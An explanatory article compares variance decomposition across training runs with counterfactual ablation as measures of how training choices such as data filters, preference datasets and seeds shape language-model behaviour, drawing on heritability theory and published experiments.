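# Variance decomposition across training runs and counterfactual ablation as measures of what shapes model behaviour

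## What does it mean for a training choice to matter?

Variance decomposition across training runs and counterfactual ablation are two ways to measure how much a choice made in training an AI model affects its behaviour. In a variance decomposition, researchers compare many models whose training differed in several ways and estimate what fraction of the variation in behaviour is associated with each difference, much as geneticists divide the variation in height between genes and environment. In a counterfactual ablation, researchers remove or replace one element of a training procedure, train again and look at what has changed. People tend to read the result of either method as the importance of a choice, but the two methods can rank the same choices in opposite orders.

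### Training runs and training choices

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts these weights. A *training run* is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. A *training choice* is anything a developer sets before or during the run, such as the dataset, a filter on the data, the network's architecture, or the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is.

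Few developers publish all their training choices, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The developers choose the sources, the method for removing duplicates, the proportions of the mix and how often to repeat the better documents. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues texts but is not yet an assistant.

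Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. In preference training, it sees pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and learns to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward, for instance by passing an automatic check. At each stage, someone has to choose the prompts, the replies or the rewards. The boundaries between stages are not strict. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately put instruction data into the middle of base training.

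The order of the training stages is also a choice. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the order used for several open models. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. One line of Olmo 3 models skips supervised fine-tuning.

The public record is less detailed for the large commercial models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text as a band, more than 10 trillion tokens, and lists the kinds of text, including prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. Whether to use such a classifier is a training choice in the sense used here.

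Repeating a full training run takes a lot of time and hardware. Ettinger and colleagues put the time for their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about nine days of post-training. Researchers who want many runs therefore tend to use small models or repeat only the late stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) does both, forking a partly trained model with a billion weights into six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web text, mathematics or text about safety, and all six then went through identical post-training. The branches are compared as separate runs, although they share their first 49 billion tokens.

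### What the seed fixes

Two runs with identical choices still produce different models because training uses random numbers. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it determines the run's random elements, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. To study their effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes in *PolyPythias*. The runs at each size used the same data, code and settings and differed only in seed. The software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into training sequences of equal length, so changing the seed changes not only the order of the sequences but also their contents, and each run includes sequences that occur in no other.

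Some experimenters give the initial weights and the data order separate seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a small model for each way of varying the seeds. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error in predicting the next token) was 0.0082 when both seeds changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs give a rough estimate, but either source of chance alone seems to produce nearly the whole spread, so the two can't be treated as separate portions that add up to the total.

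What a seed controls also depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights but not the data shuffling. All three runs therefore used the training data in the same order, and the spread between them left out the effect of data order, an ordinary source of variation. Runs can also differ when the seed is fixed. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), which studies a medical network much smaller than a language model, traces some of the difference between runs to graphics processors that do not always perform the same additions in the same order.

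It is more useful to treat the random seed as chance than as a training choice. Developers set the seed, but they have no reason to prefer 42 to 123 before seeing the results. Variation from the hardware that remains when the seed is fixed also counts as chance.

### From behaviour to a score

Both methods need a *behaviour score*, which is a number measured on the finished model. The simplest example is the refusal rate, the fraction of a fixed set of prompts that the model refuses. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This test is crude, since a model can apologise and then comply, but they found that it agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99% of replies.

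Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured nearly the opposite quantity. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and had a second language model judge whether each reply gave substantial help. Their harmfulness score is the fraction of requests the model fulfilled. Random sampling of replies adds another source of noise, because the same model can get a different score each time someone runs the test. When they repeated the test five times on a single model, the results varied enough to affect how a researcher would interpret them. Turning off random sampling removes this noise and leaves the differences that come from training.

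Measuring other behaviours requires comparing a model's answers under two conditions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, study cognitive biases such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. To measure anchoring, they ask the model for an allocation twice, once plainly and once after a question that mentions 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A score near zero means no systematic bias.

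How much a training choice matters depends on the score used to measure behaviour. The same choice can change the refusal rate on harmful prompts without affecting anchoring.

### Two questions in one

Someone who asks what matters in training may want to know why these models differ from one another, or what this model would have done had one choice been different. The question "what shaped the behaviour?" can mean either, and in conversation people switch between the two meanings without noticing.

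The six branches that Lu and colleagues trained show how much a training choice's importance can depend on the question being asked. All six received the same instruction examples about safety and refusal, and Lu and colleagues credit these examples with installing the refusals they later measured. Because the examples were the same for every branch, they do not explain why one branch refuses more often than another, but a model trained without them might well have refused far less often. Comparing the six branches cannot test this, because the experiment did not include a branch trained without the examples.

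A training choice that was the same in every run can't account for any of the variation in any score across those runs, however much changing it would affect that score.

Genes cause people to have two arms. Yet, as the essay *Heritability* points out, the number of arms can have low heritability, meaning that genetic differences account for little of the variation in the population. Hardly anyone differs in the relevant genes, and the few differences in arm count come mostly from accidents. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). The genetic variance of a trait may be small because the genes have little influence on it, or because everyone in the population carries the same influential genes, and an analysis of the variation cannot distinguish the two. The same argument applies to a data filter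 in place of the genes.

The question about differences can therefore be answered only for a specified *population of runs*, meaning the set of runs being compared and how often each value of each choice occurs in it. Philosophers of biology have debated whether this makes the answer depend on the investigator. C. Kenneth Waters distinguished potential difference makers, which would change an outcome if they varied, from actual difference makers, which do vary in a given population and account for the differences found there. In his example, the classical experiments on eye colour in fruit flies, many things could have altered eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies, and it explained all the variation. Waters held that this gene is the actual difference maker as a matter of fact, whatever the investigator's interests. Northcott (2009) replied in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually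 Different?* that whoever picks the population has already settled which causes can vary. For example, if all the flies had a protein that the eye needs, comparing them could not identify that protein as a cause.

Northcott's reply seems right, and it matters in practice for training runs because the researcher often builds the population. If Lu and colleagues had added a seventh branch without the refusal examples, those examples would probably have accounted for part of the variation, even though the other six models were unchanged.

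The counterfactual question is also incomplete, because "had one choice been different" doesn't specify how the choice would have differed. A developer can compare a filtered run with an unfiltered one or with one that used a milder filter, and has no reason to expect the same answer from both comparisons. The value that replaces the original is called the *reference value*, and the developer must choose it before starting an ablation.

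Tracking a score from stage to stage within one run shows when a behaviour changed, but it doesn't answer either question. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model through training, using a language model to judge which values its replies favour. Support for safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning on instructions, fell during DPO and changed little during reinforcement learning. These results don't show what the final model would have been like with other preference data, or why it differs from one that another developer trained.

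### An imaginary population of runs

We can compare the two methods using a made-up example with simple numbers. A very large set of training runs follows the same recipe except for two choices and the seed. Each run's behaviour score is its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts.

| What differs between runs | Effect on the refusal rate | How common it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data filter | Raises it by 20 percentage points | 98% of runs use it |
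| Preference dataset A instead of B | Raises it by 8 percentage points | 50% of runs use A |
| Seed | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points | Differs in every run |

In symbols, the score of a run is

*Y* = *b* + 20*F* + 8*P* + *e*,

where *b* is the refusal rate to expect with no filter and dataset B, *F* is 1 if the run used the filter and 0 if not, *P* is 1 for dataset A and 0 for dataset B, and *e* is the contribution of the seed, which averages zero. The base rate *b* has to be low enough for the additions to fit under 100%.

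The effects are additive. The filter makes a 20-point difference whichever preference dataset and seed the run used, so there is no *interaction*, the part of an effect that depends on another choice or on the seed. Real training choices often do interact. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the branch with safety text and the branch with web text refused about equally often after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by about 24 points in the safety branch and about 32 in the web branch, so the effect of the earlier text depended on the later stage.

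The two choices are also independent, which means dataset A is as common among runs with the filter as among runs without it. Actual developers' choices may well not be independent, since a company that filters its data carefully is likely to be careful about its preference data too.

The seed noise is realistic in size, though perhaps slightly too large. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 2 to 8 points, depending on the score, and differed most in refusals of harmless requests. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the same small model, fine-tuned on the same data, had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82. Lu and colleagues report smaller spreads across three seeds, 1.5 points or less for the refusal lost in preference training. The filter's 20-point effect and near-universal use have no such source. They describe a choice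 with a large effect that almost every developer makes the same way. Only twenty of every thousand runs in the population lack the filter.

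## How is variation across training runs divided among training choices?

A variance decomposition starts by measuring how much the runs in a population differ. The measure is the *variance* of a behaviour score, which is the average squared distance between a run's score and the mean of all runs. If half the runs refuse 20% of the harmful prompts and half refuse 28%, the mean is 24%, every run lies 4 points from it, and the variance is 16. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to picture, but unlike the variance it does not add up across independent contributions. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, credit Mattner with the result that the variance and its multiples are the only continuous, non-negative measures of spread with this additive property.

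### The share of one choice

To find out how much of the variance goes with one training choice, sort the runs into groups by the value of that choice. The runs then differ in two ways, because the groups have different means and because the runs inside each group differ from one another. The law of total variance states that these two parts make up the whole:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)].

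Here *Y* is the behaviour score and *X* the training choice. E[*Y* | *X*] is the mean score of the runs that have the same value of *X*, and Var(*Y* | *X*) is the variance among those runs. Larger groups get more weight in both terms. The *variance share* of choice *i* is the part between the groups, divided by the whole:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*).

In the imaginary population, where 98% of runs have the data filter and its effect is 20 points, the overall mean is 0.4 points below the mean of the filtered runs and 19.6 points above the mean of the unfiltered ones. The variance between the groups is 0.98 × 0.4² + 0.02 × 19.6² = 7.84. For a choice with two values, this calculation simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)*a*², where *p* is the fraction of runs with one of the values and *a* is the difference between the group means.

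| Source of variation | Variance | Variance share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data filter | 0.98 × 0.02 × 20² = 7.84 | 24% |
| Preference dataset | 0.5 × 0.5 × 8² = 16 | 49% |
| Seed | 3² = 9 | 27% |
| Total | 32.84 | 100% |

The filter changes a run's refusal rate two and a half times as much as the dataset does, but its share of the variance is half as large. Even the seed has a larger share. The filter's share is small because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the runs are evenly split and about 0.02 when 98% of them have the same setting. The unfiltered runs are far from the mean, but there are too few of them to add much to the variance.

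### Interactions and the total share

The shares in the table add up to 100% partly because the effects in this population are additive. Suppose instead that dataset A makes up for a missing filter. Runs with dataset A now score *b* + 28 with or without the filter, while runs with dataset B still score *b* + 20 with it and *b* without it.

The filter now adds 20 points to the score of a run with dataset B and nothing to that of a run with dataset A. Its average effect is 10 points, which gives a variance of 0.0196 × 10² = 1.96. The choice of dataset makes a difference of 8 points in filtered runs and 28 in the rare unfiltered ones, or 8.4 on average, which gives a variance of 17.64. Adding 9 for the seed brings the sum to 28.60, while the total variance of the scores is 30.56. The remaining 1.96 is the variance of the interaction, which is what is left of each combination's expected score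 after subtracting the overall mean and the average effects of the filter and the dataset.

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) does the same for any number of choices. As Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, set it out, the pieces come one after another:

*f*₀ = E[*Y*]

*f*ᵢ = E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] − *f*₀

*f*ᵢⱼ = E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ] − *f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ − *f*₀

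and so on for groups of three and more. Each piece contains only what the smaller ones have left over. If the choices are independent of one another, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition in 1948. Ilya Sobol' made it a standard tool of sensitivity analysis in 1993, and engineers now use it to ask which uncertain inputs drive the output of a simulation. They call *S*ᵢ the first-order Sobol' index.

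Ten training choices already have 1,023 such pieces, so researchers seldom report them all. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), Homma and Saltelli proposed a shorter summary in 1996. The *total share* of a choice is its variance share plus every interaction in which it takes part. With *X*₋ᵢ for everything except choice *i*, including the seed, it can be written as

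*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*),

which is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing everything else. In the modified example the filter has a variance share of 6% and a total share of 13%, and the dataset has 58% and 64%. With the seed's 29%, the total shares sum to 106%, because the interaction between filter and dataset enters twice. A further measure, the Shapley value, avoids this by dividing each interaction equally among the choices involved. It would give 10% to the filter, 61% to the dataset and 29% to the seed.

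A training choice can have a variance share of 0 and a total share of 100%. Gao and Zhao consider a score that is the product of two independent quantities, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A comparable case in training could be a behaviour that appears only when two stages use the same prompt format. Knowing one stage's format doesn't help predict the score, so both choices have a variance share of 0. But once one format is fixed, the other determines the score, so both have a total share of 100%.

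The variance that remains after fixing every training choice, E[Var(*Y* | all choices)], is called the *seed residual*. By the formula above, it equals the seed's total share, so it includes any interaction between the seed and the training choices. Such interactions are probably common, since there is no particular reason to expect a seed that raises the refusal rate with dataset A to raise it with dataset B. An experimenter could separate them out by using the same seeds for every recipe, but this is rarely worth the trouble because the seed counts as chance. In real experiments, the residual also contains noise from the hardware and from sampling the model's replies.

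### Choices that go together

For the shares to sum to 100%, the training choices must also be independent. Suppose, with the original additive effects, that the runs are still split evenly between the datasets but all the runs without a filter used dataset B. Filtered runs now score about 24.1 points higher than unfiltered ones, up from 20, because they are also more likely to have dataset A. The gap between the datasets widens from 8 points to 8.8 for the same reason. The variance shares become 31.5% for the filter, 53.7% for the dataset and 25% for the seed, about 110% in all. The filter and the dataset still affect a model as they did before, but each one's share now includes some of the other's effect.

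The total share fails in the opposite direction. Hart and Gremaud consider the sum of two normally distributed inputs with equal variance and a correlation of *ρ*. Each input has a first-order share of (1 + *ρ*)/2, and the interaction is −*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, the first-order shares are 75% each, the interaction is −50%, and the total shares are only 25% each. A sum has no interaction in the ordinary sense, so the negative term only makes the terms add up to 100%. As Hart and Gremaud say, the terms can no longer be interpreted as contributions to the variance.

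Statisticians have proposed several ways to extend the decomposition to correlated inputs, but none keeps all the good properties of the original. A researcher who trains the models can more simply assign the training choices independently of one another.

### Heritability and twins

Geneticists divided up variance in this way long before language models existed. Barry, Walker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of heritability in *How to estimate heritability* (2022). Broad heritability is the fraction of a trait's variation that is associated with all genetic variation. Narrow heritability counts only additive effects, which sum across genes, so it leaves out dominance (an interaction between a person's two copies of one gene) and epistasis (an interaction between different genes).

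In the notation used here, broad heritability is the variance share of all the genes together, treated as one choice. Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, gives an example in which a trait is higher only in people who carry both of two genes. If half the population carries each gene, carrying both raises the trait by 2 units, and the environment adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, then broad heritability is 75% and narrow heritability is 50%, with the 25-point difference coming from the interaction between the genes.

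The shortcut *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² also has a counterpart in genetics. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008), the variance due to a purely additive gene is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*², with the factor of two because people carry two copies. Genes are known to interact in the cell, but most genetic variance, often close to 100%, looks additive. The paper suggests this is because many gene variants are rare. In one model, two genes affect a trait only through their interaction. The additive part is zero if both variants have a frequency of one half, but 88% of the genetic variance if both have a frequency of 10%. A filter used in nearly all training runs produces the same result. In the modified example, the filter's effect is either 20 points or zero, depending on the dataset, but the interaction accounts for only 6% of the variance.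 A small interaction term is therefore weak evidence that two training choices work separately.

Geneticists cannot assign genes to people, so they compare relatives. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. The usual model divides the variance of a trait into an additive genetic part *A*, a part *C* from the environment that twins share, and a part *E* from everything else. The correlation between identical twins is then *r*_MZ = *A* + *C*, and between fraternal twins it is *r*_DZ = *A*/2 + *C*. (MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic and dizygotic.) Subtracting removes the shared environment and leaves half of *A*, which gives Falconer's formula:

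*h*² = 2(*r*_MZ − *r*_DZ).

Hill and colleagues averaged the correlations for 86 traits in Australian twins and found 0.58 for identical pairs and 0.29 for fraternal pairs. The formula gives a heritability of 58% and a shared-environment contribution of zero. For the 42 traits measured clinically, such as height and blood pressure, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.35, which give a heritability of 64% and a shared-environment contribution of 3%.

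The formula assumes that the shared environment makes identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones, that parents do not choose partners who resemble them, and that genetic effects are additive. Two correlations are not enough to test all of these assumptions. Hussain (2025), in *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies*, argues that twin data cannot reliably separate additive effects from dominance, so the result is better read as an approximation to broad heritability.

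Twin comparisons also work for training runs, through a formula from sensitivity analysis known as pick-freeze. If two runs share the value of one choice and draw everything else afresh, the correlation between their scores equals that choice's share of the variance. The same is true of a set of choices, provided that the choices are independent. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds share every training choice, so in the original imaginary population their scores would have a correlation of 0.73, the sum of the shares of the filter and the dataset. The ten PolyPythias runs at each model size also share a recipe and differ in their seeds.

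Two models fine-tuned in different ways from the same base model share the seed of the pretraining run. If the filter acts on the pretraining data and the preference dataset enters later, they also share the filter, but not necessarily the dataset. Their correlation would then be 0.24 plus whatever part of the seed's 27% comes from pretraining. This would be the variance share of the base model as a whole, which is larger than the share of the choices that went into it.

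A choice's total share is half the average squared difference between two runs that are identical except that the choice has been redrawn, divided by the variance. For the filter, a second draw differs from the first in 3.92% of pairs, so the numerator is half of 0.0392 × 400, which is again 7.84. Running such pairs is close to an ablation, except that the new value is drawn at random from the population.

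Stamate, Magoulas and Thomas (2015), in *Transfer learning approach for financial applications*, deliberately built twins of this sort from small networks that learned to classify credit applications and banknotes. "Identical" twins had the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of hidden nodes), and "fraternal" twins shared half of them. All networks started from random weights. They represented the environment with a filter that removed up to 40% of the training examples. They wanted to breed networks that learn new tasks well, so they did not emphasise heritability, although earlier work on the same framework had.

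Falconer's formula may not have worked for these networks. People have so many genes that it matters little which half fraternal twins share, but the networks had only four adjustable hyperparameters, so it could matter which ones a pair shared. The imaginary population has only two choices, the filter and the dataset. The formula would give 2(0.73 − 0.24), or about 97%, if fraternal pairs always shared the filter, and 48% if they always shared the dataset. It gives the correct answer, 73%, only if the pairs share each choice equally often.

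The analogy is also loose because a training run has no fixed genome, so someone has to decide which choices count as genes. Stamate and colleagues treated the hyperparameters as the genome and the data as part of the environment. A company that fine-tunes other people's models might prefer to treat the base model as the genome. Artificial systems can have a more literal genome. In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) bred simulated robots by combining the encoded body plans of two parents. By comparing offspring with their parents, they estimated the heritability of speed at 0.74 for one encoding and 0.35 for another.

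Breeders use narrow-sense heritability to predict how far selection will shift a trait in the next generation. That use mostly doesn't apply to training runs, which don't have offspring. The measure still matters for tuning, because developers can set choices one at a time if the interactions between them are small.

The most important difference from twin studies is that a researcher who trains models can assign every factor, including the seed. Nobody can assign genes and homes to children, so twin researchers have to infer the genetic part of a trait by comparing relatives. Someone training models can estimate the shares directly, without assumptions about equal environments.

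### Estimating the shares from a table of runs

The simplest experiment trains the same number of models for every combination of choices. Suppose a researcher tries both filter settings with both datasets, using two seeds for each combination, and gets these refusal rates in percent:

| | Dataset B | Dataset A | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 9, 11 | 16, 20 | 14 |
| Filter | 28, 32 | 35, 41 | 34 |
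| Mean | 20 | 28 | 24 |

The squared distances of the eight scores from the overall mean of 24 add up to 964, the total sum of squares. The filter's part is calculated by replacing each score with the mean for its filter setting. All eight values are then 10 points from 24, so the filter contributes 8 × 10² = 800. The same calculation for the dataset gives distances of 4 points, so it contributes 8 × 4² = 128. Differences between runs in the same cell contribute 36. These three numbers add up to 964, so the interaction is zero. The parts add up exactly to the total because the table is *balanced*, with the same number of runs in every cell.

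Dividing each sum of squares by 964 gives 83% for the filter, 13% for the dataset and 4% for the seed. The seed's share is too low because the mean of only two runs in a cell shifts with their noise and ends up too close to both. The usual correction divides the seed's sum of squares, 36, by four, the number of runs minus the number of cells, which gives a seed variance of 9. Chance differences between seeds also add about 9 to each of the other sums of squares, so the researcher subtracts 9 from each before dividing by the eight runs. This leaves a slightly negative variance for the interaction, which most people would set to zero. The corrected shares are 81% for the filter, 12% for the dataset and 7% for the seed.

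These shares differ greatly from the 24%, 49% and 27% in the imaginary population, although the effects are the same, because half the runs in the table lack the filter, compared with only 2% in the population. A balanced experiment gives the shares for a population in which every value is equally common. A researcher who wants the shares for another population can weight the estimated effects and the seed variance from the table by that population's frequencies, if those frequencies are known.

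For settings with a continuous range, such as the learning rate, a full table is impractical. Van Rijn and Hutter (2018), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, studied three older machine-learning algorithms on 100 datasets, using performance results that other people had recorded at many different settings. For each dataset they fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict performance from the settings, and then applied functional ANOVA to its predictions. The calculation weights every value in a range equally, so the range a researcher chooses helps define the population. Because the predictions depend only on the settings, the shares add up to 100% without any term for the seed. Van Rijn and Hutter also warn that a setting can have a large share even when the same value is nearly always best, in which case a good default would make tuning it unnecessary.

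Often the tested values are only a sample of those of interest. For example, a developer might test five of the many preference datasets it could have commissioned and want to know how much preference data matters in general. A *random-effects model* treats the effects of the five as draws from a wider distribution and estimates that distribution's variance, *τ*², alongside the seed variance, *σ*². In a balanced experiment with *n* seeds per dataset, the estimate of *τ*² is the sample variance of the five dataset means minus *σ*²/*n*, the variance that seeds alone would produce in those means. The share of variance due to the choice of dataset is then *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

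Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes this as the difference between the finite-population variance, which covers the datasets actually tested, and the superpopulation variance, which also covers datasets that might have been tested. Suppose the five datasets raise the refusal rate by 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 points. With enough seeds, the developer can measure these five effects as precisely as it likes. But if effects in the wider population follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their standard deviation still runs from about 3 to 14 points, and only more datasets will narrow it. In his *Rejoinder* to the discussion of the paper, Gelman agrees that the superpopulation is the relevant target for generalising to new groups, and notes that five groups are too few to estimate its variance well.

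The choice of statistical model depends on what the developer will do next. If the developer will ship a model trained on one of the five datasets, the finite-population variance across those five is enough. The seed is almost always a random effect, because the next run will use a new one.

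## What does an ablation of a training choice measure?

A developer who wants to know what a data filter does in one particular recipe doesn't need a population of runs. They can train the recipe with the filter and without it, then compare the two models. The *ablation effect* is the difference between the scores. Let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the behaviour score of a run with recipe *x* and seed *s*, where *x* lists the value of every training choice, and let *x*′ be the same recipe with choice *i* set to its reference value *r*. For a single seed, the ablation effect is

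*f*(*x*, *s*) − *f*(*x*′, *s*),

and its average over seeds is

Δᵢ(*x*, *r*) = E[*f*(*x*, *s*)] − E[*f*(*x*′, *s*)].

The averaging matters because any two runs also differ by chance. Using the same seed for both doesn't solve this when the ablation changes the data, since the seed then shuffles a different set of documents.

In the imaginary population, the filter has an ablation effect of 20 points, and dataset A has an effect of 8 points when dataset B is the reference value. The filter's effect would be the same if half the runs used it instead of 98%, because the formula does not include the fraction of runs that use it. An ablation effect does depend on the reference value and the rest of the recipe. In the modified example, the filter's effect depends on the dataset, because dataset A makes up for a missing filter.

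### What to hold constant

An ablation starts from a fixed recipe, and parts of that recipe, such as the model's size and the length of training, can determine even the direction of the result. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares web text filtered for quality in various ways with the unfiltered pool. For a model with 15 million weights, training on the pool seemed unlikely ever to give a lower loss than training on four of the filtered datasets, even after 100 billion tokens. Larger models eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the pool, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. A developer who tests a filter on a small model may therefore wrongly conclude that it would help a large one.

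Next, the developer picks the reference value and decides what else to hold constant. The number of training tokens is an obvious candidate, but holding it constant means replacing the text that a filter removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They kept the total at 550 billion tokens by going through the filtered data slightly more than once. For a weaker version of the filter, they replaced the documents removed from the last part of training with others that contained suspicious keywords but had been judged harmless by a classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text similar. The two filters therefore differ both in what they remove and in what replaces it.

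Letting the token count fall would have introduced a change too, because the filtered runs would have been shorter. A filtering experiment always changes something besides the documents, so a developer has to decide which side effects to count as part of the filter's effect.

The learning rate raises the same problem. Researchers usually compare datasets with identical training settings because this seems fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a standard web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version, using three seeds for each. The standard dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Practitioners might well choose either rate. Wang and colleagues argue for tuning the settings to each dataset, because companies do this before a large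 run anyway.

This seems right for a developer who would retune, but it changes what the ablation measures. Developers mostly tune the learning rate to reduce the loss, not to get a particular refusal rate. If a new dataset leads them to use a higher learning rate, and the higher rate makes the model refuse less, a retuned ablation includes that drop in the dataset's effect, while an ablation with a fixed learning rate does not.

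Both sides of an ablation need equally careful tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) examined claims that new optimizers (the algorithms that compute each weight adjustment) train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. They traced part of the advantage to poorly tuned baselines. Against a well-tuned baseline, the fastest optimizers gave a speedup of 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

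The developer then retrains and compares the scores. Only the changed stage and those after it need repeating, so an ablation of the preference dataset can start from an existing fine-tuned model. This saves a lot of compute, but the result applies to that one starting model, and averaging over seeds accounts only for randomness in the repeated stages.

### Deleting, balancing and reversing data

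The reference value can matter more than any of these decisions. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how language models learn to choose between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers and language models both tend to put the shorter phrase first. To find out whether models learn this from such sentences, called datives, Yao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 88 million words. They either balanced the datives, so that each sentence appeared in both orders, deleted them, or switched each one to the other order.

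The score is the correlation between the difference in length of the two phrases and the model's preference for the "gave the dog a bone" order. A more negative correlation means a stronger preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

| Datives in the training text | Correlation | Ablation effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original order | −0.43 | |
| Both orders | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| Deleted | −0.24 | −0.19 |
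| Reversed order | 0.03 | −0.46 |

The correlations come from the best of three seeds in each condition, but a regression on all the seeds ranks the conditions in the same order. All three ablation effects measure how much the original datives matter, yet the largest is more than four times the smallest. Deletion shows what a model learns with no direct evidence about datives. Balancing gives the model evidence that length makes no difference, and reversal gives it evidence for the opposite preference. Balancing weakened the preference less than deletion did, though one might have expected it to weaken it more.

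Dividing −0.19 by −0.43 gives 44%, but this isn't the share of the preference that datives produced, because the same calculation with reversed sentences gives 107%. The preference that remains after deletion seems to come from English word order in general. When Yao and colleagues rearranged whole dative-free corpora so that long phrases increasingly came first, the preference for short phrases gradually disappeared.

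Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, applied similar changes to an already pretrained model. They studied statistical preemption, the theory that people learn to reject "donated the library the books" because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" instead. Their score is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the unconventional form minus that of the conventional one, in bits per word. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 5,000 sentences per condition, with five seeds, and measured the change in this score for ten verbs.

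| Fine-tuning data | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
| --- | --- |
| Three times as much of the conventional form | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally common | −0.43 |
| Three times as much of the unconventional form | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 or less in every condition, so chance in fine-tuning can't explain the differences. These figures compare each model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas an ablation effect is the difference between two conditions. The effect of the extra conventional sentences is about 1.2 bits measured against balanced data and about 1.0 bits measured against the reverse data.

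Guo and colleagues take the difference between +0.73 and −0.29 as support for preemption, because the theory predicts that a conventional form blocks its rival more strongly than extra examples of the rival can unblock it. They concede that the difference could also arise because the pretraining text already favoured the conventional forms, so more of them reinforced an existing preference, while the reverse data went against it. Neither explanation makes it obvious why tripling the unconventional form had less effect than equalising the two. Guo and colleagues regard training from scratch, as Yao and colleagues did, as the stronger test of how such preferences arise.

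*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* includes ablations of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data that show a similar asymmetry. Fine-tuning on a collection of chatbot conversations made the model favour safety-related values more, and fine-tuning on only the safer half increased the shift, although the model saw fewer examples. Likewise, a set of preference pairs about helpfulness made the model less safe, and the less safe half alone had a larger effect. Training on only the half that opposed the overall change shifted the values less. Having half as much data might explain part of that weaker shift, but it can't explain why the other half had a stronger effect than the full dataset.

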